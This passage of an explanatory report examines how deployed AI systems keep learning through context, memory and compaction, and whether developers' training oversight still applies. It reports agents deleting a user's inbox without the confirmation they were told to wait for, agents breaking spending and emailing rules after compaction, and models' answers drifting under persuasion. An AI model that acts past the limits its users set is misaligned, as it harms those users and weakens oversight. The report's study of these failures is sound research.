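# Learning after release: what AI models pick up through context, memory and continued training, and whether training oversight reaches it

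## How a language model is trained, released and then goes on learning

Continual learning is the learning an AI system does while people are using it, through changes that last. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. In a system built on one, the changes can be stored in saved notes, in the software and tools around the model, or in the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to make predictions. AI safety researchers care about this because developers shape and test a model mostly before release. After release, the system learns from users, documents and the results of its own actions, and usually nobody at the developer reviews what it learns first.

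### From random numbers to a released product

A language model's weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit in its network influences another. They start out random. During pre-training, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, the network gives each possible next token a probability. The training procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After enough repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts, a fair amount of programming and many other things that nobody specifically set out to teach it.

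After pre-training, a model continues documents. It does not reliably answer questions, and it has no particular habit of refusing dangerous ones. Post-training changes the same weights further to give the model dispositions, or stable tendencies across situations, such as answering questions and refusing dangerous ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, points out that developers do this in big batches before deployment. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights.

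The developer then stops changing the weights and tests the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Testers at the developer, and sometimes at a government institute, check, for example, whether the model will write malware and how much it would help someone who wanted a biological weapon. The freeze matters because users then get the same model that was tested, so the findings hold until the next version comes out.

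A developer therefore has control at four points. It chooses the training data and can exclude text it doesn't want the model to learn from. It chooses the reward, which determines what post-training reinforces. It chooses the tests and how much weight to give a bad result. Finally, it decides on release, including who gets access and with what safeguards. Access and safeguards can differ even for the same underlying model. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and Anthropic restricts it to vetted organisations and certain enterprise customers. In this report, "training oversight" means these four kinds of control together.

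Conversations with users can still affect the weights, but more slowly. Anthropic may use consumer chats and coding sessions to improve Claude if the user allows it, and keeps that data for five years. But the data is used to train a later version, which goes through the same training and testing before anyone uses it. The update cycle is the time a developer takes to find a problem, correct it and put the corrected system into use.

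### What can still change after release

A model's output depends on its weights and the text in its context window. The context window is everything the model can read at one time: instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and any documents the system has fetched. Freezing the weights still leaves this text free to change. Claude Fable 5.2 takes a million tokens of context, or about a dozen novels at Transformer's conversion rate. In-context learning happens when text in the window changes what the model does without changing its weights. OpenAI first demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020.

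Memory carries information between sessions by saving notes outside the model and supplying them again later. This is often done by retrieval, which means searching a store and placing the best matches in the context window. The surrounding software, which engineers call the scaffold, assembles the model's instructions, decides what to retrieve, passes the model's commands along and runs the model again after each step. Coding agents already keep files of standing instructions that they or their users revise as the work goes on. The model can also call on tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a script that the agent wrote and saved earlier. A developer could also keep changing the model's weights while the system is in use, which is called online fine-tuning.

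| Part of the system | How long a change lasts | Who can read it | How far it can move the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context window | Until the session ends or the text drops out of the window | The user sees the conversation; the developer can see the rest as well | Possibly a long way within a session, but the next one starts from the released version |
| Memory | Until someone deletes or rewrites it | Users and developers, if the memory is text; hardly anyone, if it consists of the network's internal numbers | Little per entry, with no obvious ceiling over months of use |
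| Surrounding software | Until the next edit | Whoever holds the code, usually the developer or a business customer | Far enough to turn a chatbot into an agent that works unattended |
| Tools | As long as the connection or saved script exists | Anyone with access can read a script; an outside service may be opaque | Adds actions and sources of information that the tests may not have covered |
| Weights | Until further training or a return to an earlier copy | Nobody directly; testers infer the change from behaviour | No built-in limit, and earlier skills or safety training can disappear |

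Writers disagree about how much of this counts as learning. Transformer uses the word only for changes to weights, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise separates memory and retrieval from continual learning. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, counts all of it and sorts it into three levels: learning within a session, learning through an external store, and learning through changed parameters (another word for weights). Here "continual learning" means any update that persists, in text, memory, tools or weights, because oversight depends on whether the system still behaves like the one the developer tested. The narrow usage, by which a chatbot that remembers a user's job, diet and unfinished projects has learned nothing, is defensible for the network but wrong for a question about oversight. In-context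 learning counts once something carries the text over to later sessions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also introduce notation for how a system changes after release. They describe a system by its behavioural profile, a list of values for what it can do and what it tends to do. The profile at release is b₀, and after s sessions and t turns of the current session it is bₛₜ. The sequence of these profiles is the system's trajectory. Tests before release measure b₀, but users interact with the system at later points on the trajectory.

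### Three ways in which updates differ

Updates can be bounded or unbounded. A bounded update can move the system only a limited distance from the version that the developer tested, however long the learning goes on. The distance that matters is the change in behaviour, which the size of the edit predicts poorly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment from MIT in which GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. A rule limiting how many weights may change would have allowed this edit. There is also no settled way to set a limit on behavioural change, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists bounds on drift among the problems that lack a mature theory.

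Updates can also be legible, meaning that a person or a monitoring program can read and understand them, or inscrutable. A sentence in a memory file is legible, and someone can delete it if it is harmful. A change spread over billions of weights is inscrutable, and nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from the weights. Legibility comes in degrees and depends on who is looking. ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it has synthesised about them, while Anthropic promises Claude's users a view of everything it has stored. Even someone who reads every line of a long memory file might not foresee what the model will do with the lines in combination.

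Updates also differ in how many copies of a model they reach. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context. An individual update stays with one instance, or with the instances that serve one user. A shared update reaches many instances, through a common store of notes or new weights for a model that everybody uses. A bad lesson in one person's memory file is a small problem because it affects few people, but the same lesson in shared weights could reach every customer at once.

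None of this matches the rows of the table exactly. Text memory is legible but can grow for years, and a weight change might serve a single customer. Live changes to the weights of a widely used model would be the hardest case for a developer, because they are shared, inscrutable and have no built-in bound. Current consumer memory is mostly legible and mostly specific to one user. Whether it is bounded is less clear, and depends on how much accumulated notes can change the behavior of a model whose weights stay fixed.

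### The claim under examination

The worry that all this escapes training oversight is sometimes put by analogy with human evolution, which built brains slowly while culture quickly changed what people did with them. Stripped of the analogy, it rests on three premises:

1. Released systems acquire knowledge and dispositions that training did not shape.
2. They do so faster than developers update them.
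3. What they acquire can include goals.

The alarming conclusion that a system could come to pursue something its developer never intended and could not correct in time requires all three premises. If the learning is slower than the update cycle, the developer can catch a harmful change and fix it in the next version. If the learning is fast but limited to facts and skills, the system's aims stay the same, though the developer still has to deal with misuse and error, since the system might learn something dangerous that its training data had left out. Evidence for one premise is not evidence for the others. A chatbot that learns its user's travel plans in a minute is learning faster than any developer could update it, but that is not evidence that its goals can change.

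"Training did not shape" is ambiguous because it could refer to the content a model picks up after training or to how the model uses that content. It is true of the content. Claude Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June, so any information it gives about events in October must come from text that a person or another system supplied. Training did not provide that text, but it did build the model's ability to learn from it, along with its habits about which text to believe, which instructions to follow and what to do when a document contradicts a user.

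Developers also work on those habits deliberately. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, describes an evaluation that rewards the model for correctly using what it remembers about a user. If a vegetarian asks for meal ideas, the model should suggest vegetarian ones without a reminder. The model learns about the user's diet after release, but its disposition to act on that fact comes at least partly from the developer.

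The premise has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form, which nobody disputes, is that systems take in content their developers never saw. The strong form is that this content can produce lasting dispositions that training neither instilled nor made predictable, so a careful tester of the released version would not have found them. Only the strong form threatens training oversight, and showing that a system has a memory feature does not establish it.

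### Where products stood at the end of 2026

The leading products still appear to run on frozen weights. Transformer and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative both described frontier models this way in January 2026, and the Oxford Martin group thought continual learning at scale was still some way off. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships as numbered versions within ten days of one another. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Version numbers and fixed knowledge cutoffs are what one would expect of frozen models, but they are not proof, and outsiders have little means of checking how often a company adjusts a model without changing its name.

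Persistent memory, by contrast, is now common. ChatGPT has had it since April 2024. At first it kept a list of facts, mostly saved when the user asked. Since April 2025 a background process has also drawn on past chats, and the June 2026 version revises old entries as time passes. Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users in March 2026, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported. In August, Anthropic announced a single memory for chat and for Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude now adds to this memory during the conversation, Techzine reports, and the feature is on by default, though users can switch it off for a single chat or task.

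OpenAI launched "dots" in September 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) describes them as agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers instead of waiting for someone to open a chat. In early December, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and advertised a directory of more than 10,000 plugins (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). A dot learns its owner's preferences and is meant to act before the owner asks. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how a dot stores what it has learned, but gives no sign that the weights change. Unlike a chatbot that only remembers personal details, such a system can accumulate context for months while it takes actions.

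Updating a model's weights based on its use is a smaller business so far. Trajectory, an 18-person start-up that Inc. Russia profiled in the autumn, retrains customers' openly downloadable models on feedback from their work. People stay involved in the process.

People disagree about how soon the big developers will follow, and Transformer has collected many of their views. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved in the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him that it was a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Amodei and Douglas work for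 a company that sells the technology, but they presumably also see research that outsiders do not.

With the year almost over, Douglas's forecast looks unfulfilled if a solution means a leading product whose weights change as it learns from each day's work. It looks closer to being met if good notes and a very long context window are enough. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects roughly the second outcome. He argues that further scaling of existing systems will produce learning indistinguishable from the way people learn. If he is right, the weights may stay frozen for years while the systems go on learning, and developers would mostly need to monitor text.

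## Learning from the text in the context window

When a product runs on frozen weights, anything it learns after release has to reach the model as text in the context window. The simplest case is a prompt with a few worked examples followed by a new problem. A language model given the pairs "dog, chien" and "house, maison" and then the word "bread" will usually answer "pain". The weights don't change between the first example and the answer, so any learning must happen inside the calculation that produces the answer.

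### How fixed weights can fit a new rule

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built around a component called attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The larger the dot product, the more the earlier token's value contributes to the layer's output. Training fixes how the layer computes queries, keys and values, but the resulting numbers depend on the text.

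This is enough for a kind of learning, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved for linear regression. Linear regression means finding a multiplier W such that W times each input comes as close as possible to the right answer. For N example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), the error to minimise is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent, the procedure that developers use to train networks in the first place, changes W in the direction that reduces this error fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step:

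ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If W starts at zero, the term W xᵢ disappears, and after one step W equals (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ. The prediction for a new input x_q is then

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

An attention layer can compute this sum directly, using the example inputs as keys, the new input as the query, the example answers as values and η/N as a constant factor.

Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and η = 0.4. There are two pairs, so η/N is 0.2. The first pair contributes 2 × (1 × 3) = 6 and the second 4 × (2 × 3) = 24. Together they make 30, and 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is what the rule "double the input" gives for 3. Now swap the pairs for (1, 3) and (2, 6). The same layer with the same weights returns 9, because the examples now follow the rule "triple the input". The layer doesn't store either rule anywhere. (The learning rate in this example is a convenient one. With η = 0.2, a single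 step would get only halfway and predict 3.)

To test whether training would produce a layer that does this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on a stream of random regression problems, without repeating any. They then compared its predictions on 10,000 new problems with those of one gradient descent step, and the two agreed almost perfectly. After a correction for scale, the trained weights roughly matched the ones in the proof. The layer also behaved like gradient descent on numbers outside its training range, where both did badly. Networks with several layers outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer and matched a faster variant of it.

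All of this concerns a simplified transformer whose attention layers leave out softmax, the operation that normally turns the comparison scores into positive shares adding up to one. Each example's input and answer are also already joined in one token, unlike in ordinary text. Von Oswald and colleagues relaxed both conditions. For instance, they found that a two-layer network learns to copy each answer next to its input and then performs the gradient step. But the match with gradient descent was worse with softmax, and they limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression.

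Researchers disagree about whether large language models do anything similar. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on real language tasks and found that the two behaved alike in several respects. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found that the two change outputs differently in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on natural text. They also object that the weights in the proofs don't resemble those of real models, and that the supporting experiments trained networks specifically to learn in context, whereas a language model picks up the ability from predicting text. *From Words to Numbers* (2024), a study of GPT-4 and Claude 3 fitting linear and non-linear functions from examples, describes the question as still debated. The theoretical work that *Context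 Collapse* (2026) summarises is mostly about regression. The proofs therefore show that fixed weights can support real learning, but they are weak evidence about what a commercial model does with a long prompt.

### Selecting an ability or learning a new one

The French example suggests a more modest explanation, in which context selects among abilities the model gained in training. The two pairs showed the model which of those abilities to use, but didn't teach it any French.

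*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model works out what to do from the kinds of inputs and answers in the examples, without using how they are paired. For instance, a list of film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest the task. In task learning, the model learns the pairing itself. Giving wrong answers in the examples helps tell the two apart, because this should hurt performance if the model is learning the pairing. In some language tasks, wrongly labelled examples still improve performance, which is hard to explain without task recognition.

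But selection can't fully explain in-context learning. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) gave models tasks that pre-training very probably never contained, and the models learned the tasks from the examples. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* found that task learning improves considerably with larger models and more examples, while task recognition works in small models and doesn't gain much from scale. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pre-training, and that in-context learning is worse where the competition is stronger. These results are evidence against the view that selection will remain the main mechanism as models grow.

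A model can also combine familiar rules, which falls between choosing a familiar task and inferring an unfamiliar one. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a review, treats these as three separate cases. For example, a robot that already knows how to sort objects by colour and how to place them in a given order might learn from a demonstration that a job requires both.

For training oversight, these cases differ in how much a tester could have found before release. If a prompt only selects an existing ability, a tester could have found that ability by trying enough prompts. If a prompt combines things the model had already learned, all the parts were present before release, but nobody can test every combination. If the model infers a new rule from the text, a tester can at most examine beforehand how readily the model adopts such rules.

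### Knowledge that training never supplied

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so a model can't have learned much of it in pre-training. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether models could translate it using material from a linguist's grammar book, a word list and a set of translated sentences. The models did worse than a person who had studied the same material. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could process the whole book at once, translated English into Kalamang about as well as that person. Gemini must have learned at least the vocabulary from the context window.

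The model's use of the grammar book was less impressive than the result suggests. In work presented in 2025, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations of grammar from its translated example sentences and found that nearly all the benefit came from the sentences. The models seem to have worked mostly from these examples, whereas a person learning from a grammar has to connect a rule in one chapter with an exception in another and a word list at the back.

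Text in the context window can also override what a model learned in training. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well models answer questions with known answers when another statement comes first. A false statement cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy also fell, though by less, when the added statement was true, so part of the drop comes from extra text disrupting the model rather than from the model learning something false.

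### Whether reading and argument change a model's opinions

A change of opinion is closer to a change of disposition than learning a new word or a wrong fact is, since a model's answers to moral and political questions partly reflect what its developer taught it in post-training. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary use changes a model's opinions.

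In each experiment, the model answers a question, does a task that fills its context window, and then answers the same question again. "Belief" here means only what the model says or does when asked, with no claim about what goes on inside it. In the paper's notation, a belief shift is a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where p(y | x, ∅) is the probability of answer y to question x with nothing else in the context, and c is the text that has since accumulated. The definition for actions is the same, with action a in place of answer y.

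The second stage used four tasks. In debate, two models with opposing views tried to convince each other. In persuasion, one model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds using a prescribed technique, such as citing facts or appealing to empathy. Both tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, and each question was run three times. One dilemma concerned street artists who wanted to put on a loud performance before their permits came through.

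The other two tasks involved no attempt to persuade. In the reading task, the model summarised one of 14 political works, with a limit of 80,000 words. The works ranged from Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* to Marx's *Capital*. In the research task, an agent searched the web for material about one of the works and wrote a report. Before and after the task, the model answered 51 political survey questions on subjects such as gun control and rent control.

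Geng and colleagues measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two positions and rate its agreement from 0 to 100. To measure behaviour, they either asked the model what it would do or gave it simulated tools and a job to finish. In one job, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to admit or refuse a traveller with missing documents. A second model, GPT-5-mini, judged which political position the decision implied. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that shifted, followed by the percentage for behaviour.

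| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
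| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5 changed its stated position on more than half of the questions after ten rounds of debate. Claude changed its positions less, which Geng and colleagues attribute partly to its tendency to refuse the safety requests. Doing research changed at most about a tenth of each model's stated beliefs. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is because research agents collect short excerpts and summaries, while reading puts a long, coherent text in the context window.

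Grok 4's 27.2% is an average over all 14 works, although the paper's abstract attributes it to texts from the opposing position. The paper's figures for each work show that Grok 4 changed on average about 34% of its answers after a conservative work and about 20% after a progressive one. Two conservative works, Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, each changed 51% of its answers. The models mostly began with progressive answers, which left them more room to move right. Grok 4 only read these texts and its weights stayed the same, so Geng's description of it as "trained on" them in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) is misleading.

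If overseers knew which part of a book changes a model's answers, they might be able to remove it. For three conservative works and ten survey topics, Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each topic. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers, the same share as with the full text, so filtering out sentences about gun control, for example, would not have protected its answers on that topic. Geng and colleagues conclude that a work's overall framing matters more than its specific information. But Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when given only the 50 most relevant sentences, so either the framing or the specific information seems to be enough.

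Stated beliefs and behaviour often changed by different amounts. After debate, Claude's behaviour shifted on 40% of questions and its stated beliefs on 25%, while GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted more than its behaviour. Stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds of persuasion, whereas behaviour kept changing throughout the conversation. A developer who only asked a model for its opinions could therefore miss a change in what it does. Experiments on goal drift and on harmful examples in context test whether a model still pursues the objective it was given, which these results don't measure.

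### Would the answers have changed anyway?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question even if it reads nothing in between. The obvious control is to ask twice without the debate or the book and count the changes. Geng and colleagues report no such control. They test whether the share of changed answers is greater than zero, and in AIhub's article Geng cites statistical significance as evidence that the shifts "are not noise but systematic". But that share can't be negative, so a model that changed a few answers at random after every book would also pass the test.

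Other studies suggest how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked models yes-or-no questions ten times each in a clean conversation, and 95.9% of the answers agreed with the majority for their question. At that rate, two answers to the same question would differ at most about 8% of the time. Temkit's questions, such as whether a meal is healthy, include many easy ones. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgments about healthcare, models gave their most common answer in 63% to 84% of trials, depending on the question, though they had five or seven options to choose from. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found models generally consistent over six repeats of each scenario, with Claude 4 Sonnet among the steadiest. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in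 *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, found small models much less reliable, typically answering 50% to 80% of questions consistently over ten repeats.

Random variation can't account for the largest results. A model that answered a two-way question at random each time would change its answer at most half the time on average. GPT-5 changed its answers 54.7% of the time after debate, slightly above that limit, and 72.7% of the time after persuasion, far above it. Grok 4's change after conservative reading is also real. After Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, its answers moved about 55 points away from their starting side on the agreement scale, whereas random changes would mostly cancel out.

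The middling results are harder to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B changed between 22.8% and 24.4% of its stated beliefs under debate and under every persuasion technique. That might reflect how persuadable it is, or how often it changes its answers to hard questions anyway. The choice of questions makes it harder to tell, because Geng and colleagues chose ones on which models disagreed, and a single model is probably unsure about those too. Grok 4 changed 27.5% of its political answers after reading Marx, but its average movement on the agreement scale was about zero, so those changes look more like wavering than persuasion.

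For political questions, the research condition partly makes up for the missing control. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs after research, so its answers can't vary much between runs, and most of its shift after reading is probably genuine. The behavioural results are less reliable. Gemini's choices changed by 23% to 33% after each of the 14 works, whether left-wing or right-wing, and by a similar amount after research, so much of that change could be variation between runs. Some of the reported averages for reading also don't match the figures for individual works, which give GPT-5 a stated shift of about 10% instead of 13.5%, and Grok 4 a behavioural shift of about 33% instead of 23%.

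A proper control would have to run alongside the main experiment, since commercial models can change without a change of name. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), the rate at which a model gave to a partner it knew nothing about rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days under the same model name. Most of the effects in that study held up better in direction than in size. Geng and colleagues' results call for the same caution. Argument and long reading can shift a model's answers, and conservative books shifted Grok 4's a lot, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

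### How far accumulation goes

Evidence on repetition suggests that adding more text to the context does not keep moving a model further. Temkit put up to 50 earlier yes-or-no judgments before a new one, most of them with the same verdict. Across twelve models, this moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier judgments had as much effect as fifty. The shift was about twice as large on questions where a model was already uncertain as on those where it had seemed sure. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) found that as an assertion was repeated more times in the context, the model's next-token probabilities eventually settled. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) detected no effect from repetition alone in simulated social media, and contrasts this with GPT-5's large shift after debate.

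New material affects models differently from repetition. In Geng and colleagues' tests, longer excerpts from conservative works generally produced larger shifts, up to the longest they tried, 80,000 tokens. Progressive works had their effect early or not at all. Even when an effect levels off, it can leave the model wrong, as when a model settles on a false answer after three repetitions. It is also unclear whether better models will resist more. Geng says in AIhub's article that more capable models often shifted further, perhaps because they take in more of what they read, while Temkit found somewhat less bias in the larger models of the same family.

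*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) proposes a feedback loop that could keep a model drifting. The model's guesses about what a user really wants stay in the context as part of its replies, and later guesses build on them, so the user's latest message counts for less and less. Yao offers an argument and an invented example, but no experiments. Temkit's results are some evidence against the strong version of this claim, since earlier answers influenced later ones but the influence stopped growing. However, Temkit's test used yes-or-no judgments on unrelated items, which are not much like months of confiding in an assistant.

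### Length, use and loss

An agent that reads code and tool results all day can fill even a million-token context window, and the surrounding software then has to drop or condense some of the text. Longer windows also take much more computation. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons.

A model may use material poorly even when it all fits in the window. Among the work that Temkit reviews, Liu and colleagues found that models make better use of the beginning and end of a long context than of the middle, and Laban and colleagues found that performance declines as conversations grow longer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that with extra text in the context, models expressed more confidence in the same partial solution and tended to check their work less. Models have even more difficulty with material whose parts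 depend on one another, as the Kalamang grammar showed. A new employee who has read the manuals and sat through a year of meetings can usually explain why a procedure exists, but a model with the manuals and meeting records in its window may find the right paragraph and still miss that a later decision made it obsolete.

The greatest limit is that the learning disappears with the text. In Geng and colleagues' notation, ending the session removes the context c and returns the model to p(y | x, ∅). A developer or user can undo a bad lesson by starting a new session, without knowing which sentence caused it. This stops working once the software saves a summary of the session and supplies it to the next one.

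## Persistent memory and retrieval

A saved summary makes a lesson available after the session that produced it. Most memory systems work in a loop. They write something down, condense it with older notes and store the result. When a new request arrives, they retrieve the entries that match it best, then record how the task went. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li et al., 2026) contrasts this with retrieval from a fixed collection of documents, where an error affects a single lookup. When a system keeps rewriting its memory, it can retrieve an earlier error that then influences what it writes next.

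### Writing notes and rewriting them

Early memory systems followed rules that developers set in advance, such as when to summarise and when to discard information. In many newer systems, the model manages its own notes. Lam and colleagues describe four actions it can choose from: adding, updating, deleting and retrieving entries. Some developers train models to make these choices by rewarding success at later tasks.

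A model can introduce errors when it first writes a note. If a user says she hopes to run a marathon next spring, the model might record that she "runs marathons". *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) documents a case in which the model recorded plans as an ongoing activity and linked facts that the conversation had never connected. As the system extracted and merged its notes again in later rounds, more of them gave the wrong time for an event or changed its status, for example from planned to done. Other settings also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not be the only cause.

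Models rely heavily on such notes. In a test that changed one memory and kept everything else the same, distorting the memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points across three open models. Removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed the memory. These figures measure how much the models depend on a memory, not how often memories go wrong.

Lam and colleagues use the term semantic drift for the gradual distortion that repeated summarising causes. In their example, a user says he likes mildly spicy food. The next summary records that he likes spicy food, a later one that he loves very spicy food, and the agent ends up recommending ghost pepper wings. They invented the example and didn't measure how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. Each summary is based on the previous one, so once the word "mildly" is lost, later summaries can't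 recover it.

The evidence conflicts on how quickly rewriting ruins a memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning problems. The model could solve all 19 without memory. Over repeated rounds, the system then condensed the model's experience into notes and gave it those notes. By the tenth round, the model solved only ten of the same 19 puzzles (52.6%). The rewriting had dropped useful details and introduced rules that didn't hold.

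*Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) reports a much more stable system. It reorganised its notes on nine long dialogues for up to 20 cycles, about ten times as many as it would run in practice. The rate of invented content in newly synthesised notes started at about a quarter and did not grow. Retention of rare facts and the quality of answers each fell by roughly 12–13%. The conflict between the two studies may arise because the 20 cycles reworked the same dialogues, while GPT-5.4's notes had to absorb a stream of experience. In the puzzle study, a static version of the memory stayed at 100% even after 50 rounds of refreshing.

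It also matters whether the system keeps the originals. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) argues that a system with raw copies can recover a dropped detail when a later question needs it, so its error should stay roughly flat. A system that throws the originals away can't do this, and its error should grow faster than the number of summaries, because a stored mistake also affects which notes the system retrieves when it writes the next summary.

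### Rules that disappear under compression

A system also has to summarise within a session when the text no longer fits in the context window. In this process, called compaction, a model replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. The summary focuses on the task, its current state and the next steps. An instruction such as "don't delete anything until I confirm" isn't a step in the task, so the model may leave it out.

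In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, wrote that she had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on this incident. They asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

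The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the 75 sessions without it, 28 (37%) ended in deletions. The other two deletions happened even though the summary still included the instruction, so keeping a rule in the context doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models from different developers and found the same failure. Each agent received a rule, did a long stretch of harmless work and then got a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, the violation rate was 30% overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a larger set of compacted sessions, some of which involved tampering, agents broke the rule 38% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the summary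 kept it.

Violation rates depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. On company rules, GLM-5.1's rate was 7% when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, so testing GLM-5.1 alone would not have revealed the problem.

The rules that disappeared were mostly ones that a company might give an agent after release, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a spending limit of $100. Violations of these rose by 50 points, compared with 6 points for things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction removed what the model had learned from its context and mostly left what it had learned in training. It therefore moves a system back towards the released version, which is reassuring for a developer but bad for a business that controls its agent through written instructions.

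The software loses more instructions when it compresses a conversation more heavily. In Chen's tests, reducing the length limit for summaries from 300 words to 15 cut the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%. Wang and colleagues instead varied the length of the original conversation. With a 10,000-token conversation, the best result was about 90% of instructions kept, while the compactors they tested at full length kept an average of 17%. Instructions near the end of the conversation usually survived better than those at the start.

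Violations also depend on where a rule is stored. Many frameworks don't compact the system message, which contains the standing instructions from whoever set up the agent. A rule saved to memory has no such protection once it enters the conversation. Chen found no increase in violations for rules in the system message, but a 45-point increase when the same rules came from a memory entry.

### How a system finds a memory

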